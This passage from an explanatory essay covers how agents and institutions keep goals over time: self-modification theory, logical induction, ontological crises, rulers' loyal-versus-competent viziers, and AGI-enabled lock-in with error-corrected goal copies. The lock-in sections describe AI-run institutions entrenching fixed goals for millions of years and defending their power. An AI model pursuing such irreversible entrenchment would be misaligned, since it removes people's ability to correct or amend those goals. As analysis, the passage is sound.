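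The proof that such agents have no reason to modify themselves requires strong assumptions. In the main result, each self-modification can change the response to only one situation. The agent must also know, or at least not underestimate, how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. This is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, has more realistic requirements. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not had time to prove or disprove. These probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. An agent using this method can hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which is difficult for agents that rely on proof.

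But logical induction is a theory of beliefs, and an agent also needs a way to turn its beliefs into decisions. Demski and colleagues say that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet done much computation, so a commitment based on them may be foolish. An earlier attempt by Demski and others to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory didn't produce a proof that such agents would leave themselves unchanged.

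An agent that can't be sure a smarter successor would keep its goals can refuse to build one. A dominant agent with no serious rivals can do this without being overtaken. An agent still competing for power may have to choose between falling behind and handing control to a successor it doesn't fully understand.

### When the concepts in a goal prove wrong

A faithful successor may still be unable to tell what the original goal requires. Suppose a medieval king decrees that his subjects' four humours must stay in balance, and doctors later discover that the body has no such humours. The king's heirs could take the decree to mean that people should be healthy, that doctors should go on bleeding their patients, or that nothing is required anymore. Heirs who held any of these views could claim to follow the decree, and an exact copy of it wouldn't settle which of them was right.

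If an agent states its goal in terms of one ontology, or account of what the world contains, and then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

De Blanc suggests translating the goal by matching the states of the old model to those of the new one, so that actions have effects as similar as possible in both. The method suits cases where the new theory refines the old one. A map-maker who wanted a village to stay within a day's walk of a well can keep that goal after learning that the earth is round, because villages, wells and walks behave much as before. But nothing in modern medicine behaves like the four humours, so translating the king's decree would partly mean making a new decision.

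This problem can't arise in Everitt and colleagues' model because the utility functions depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which a new theory of the world doesn't change. It can arise for a goal about forests, health or happiness.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Loosemore argued that a capable AI would understand what its makers meant, but confused makers may not have meant anything definite. An agent that understood the king perfectly would know that he had never considered what he would want if humours did not exist.

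### Loyal or competent subordinates

Human rulers also have to delegate to people with goals of their own. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a competent vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed, and so when to join one.

In an illustrative example, half of all plotters are strong enough to win if the vizier helps them. The vizier's payoff is 10 for joining a strong plotter and -10 for joining a weak one, which leads to capture. The payoff for staying loyal is 4 if the ruler survives and 0 if the ruler falls. An incompetent vizier can't tell the plotters apart, so joining one is worth 0 on average and loyalty is the better choice. A competent vizier recognises the strong plotters and joins them.

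The ruler could promise a larger reward for loyalty, but can pay it only after surviving. If a ruler with a loyal vizier survives a strong plot half the time, the promise has to exceed 20 to beat the plotter's 10. If the ruler survives only one time in five, it has to exceed 50. Weak rulers therefore have the most reason to choose mediocre but loyal subordinates, even though they most need able ones.

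The governor of Cuba had this problem with two commanders he sent to Mexico. Cortés was able but defied him, and Narváez was more dependable but failed to stop Cortés.

Even a ruler whose aims never change faces a trade-off in securing a goal, because incompetent officials carry it out badly and competent ones may replace it with their own. The problem is worse with an heir, because a dead ruler can't reward or punish anyone.

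### Goals that last for millions of years

Digital agents could avoid much of this. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever human minds can, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost indefinitely. They think an institution run by such AI could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had enough power to defend itself. They argue only that this would be technically feasible.

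Human institutions drift from their founders' aims partly because members die and each generation learns those aims imperfectly. An AI official needn't die, and the institution can compare it with a stored original and restore it if it has changed. The same trustworthy AI could also fill every office, so the institution wouldn't have to choose between loyalty and competence.

Storing the goal is the easy part of keeping it fixed. Suppose the goal takes up a million bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy has a 63% chance of containing an error after one year. If the institution keeps five copies, compares them every year and corrects each bit to match the majority, the text changes only if the same bit flips in at least three copies in the same year. The chance of that happening at least once in a million years is about 1 in 100,000.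 With nine copies, the chance over a trillion years is about one in eight billion.

As with von Neumann's unreliable parts, this works only if the copies fail independently. Someone who gained control of the program that compares them could change them all at once. The institution also has to protect the minds that interpret the text, and comparing those minds would not reveal a flaw they all share. An outside threat might also eventually destroy the institution, however faithful its members are.

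Error correction preserves the founders' mistakes as reliably as everything else, so the argument depends on the first statement of the goal being right, or at least close enough, in situations the founders never imagined. The statement also has to keep its meaning when concepts change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds as well as documents, so that later officials could ask those minds what the goal means in a new case. The king's stored mind, for example, could have told his heirs whether he cared more about his subjects' health or about tradition.

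Founders who doubt their own judgement can allow amendments, but each review that could correct the goal could also corrupt it. Suppose the first statement of the goal has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the founders make it permanent at once, their chance of failure is 10%. If they first hold one review, with a 90% chance of fixing any flaw and a 5% chance of introducing a corrupt change, their chance of failure drops to about 6%. But if they hold 20 such reviews and nobody can undo a corrupt change, it rises to at least 64%. An error-prone founder may therefore do best to delay making a goal permanent, but not indefinitely.

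Stored minds don't remove the need for consistency either. Trhlik and colleagues found that language models already value lives differently depending on the kind of document they are writing. A stored mind with the same fault would give different rulings depending on how officials phrased the question, and whoever chose the wording would have some of the founder's power. The ruler who kept replacing canals, roads and railways could preserve those cyclic preferences without error, and the institution might still be digging up the same strip of land a million years later. To prevent this, the ruler would have to notice the cycle, or forbid the replacement of finished work, before making the goal permanent.
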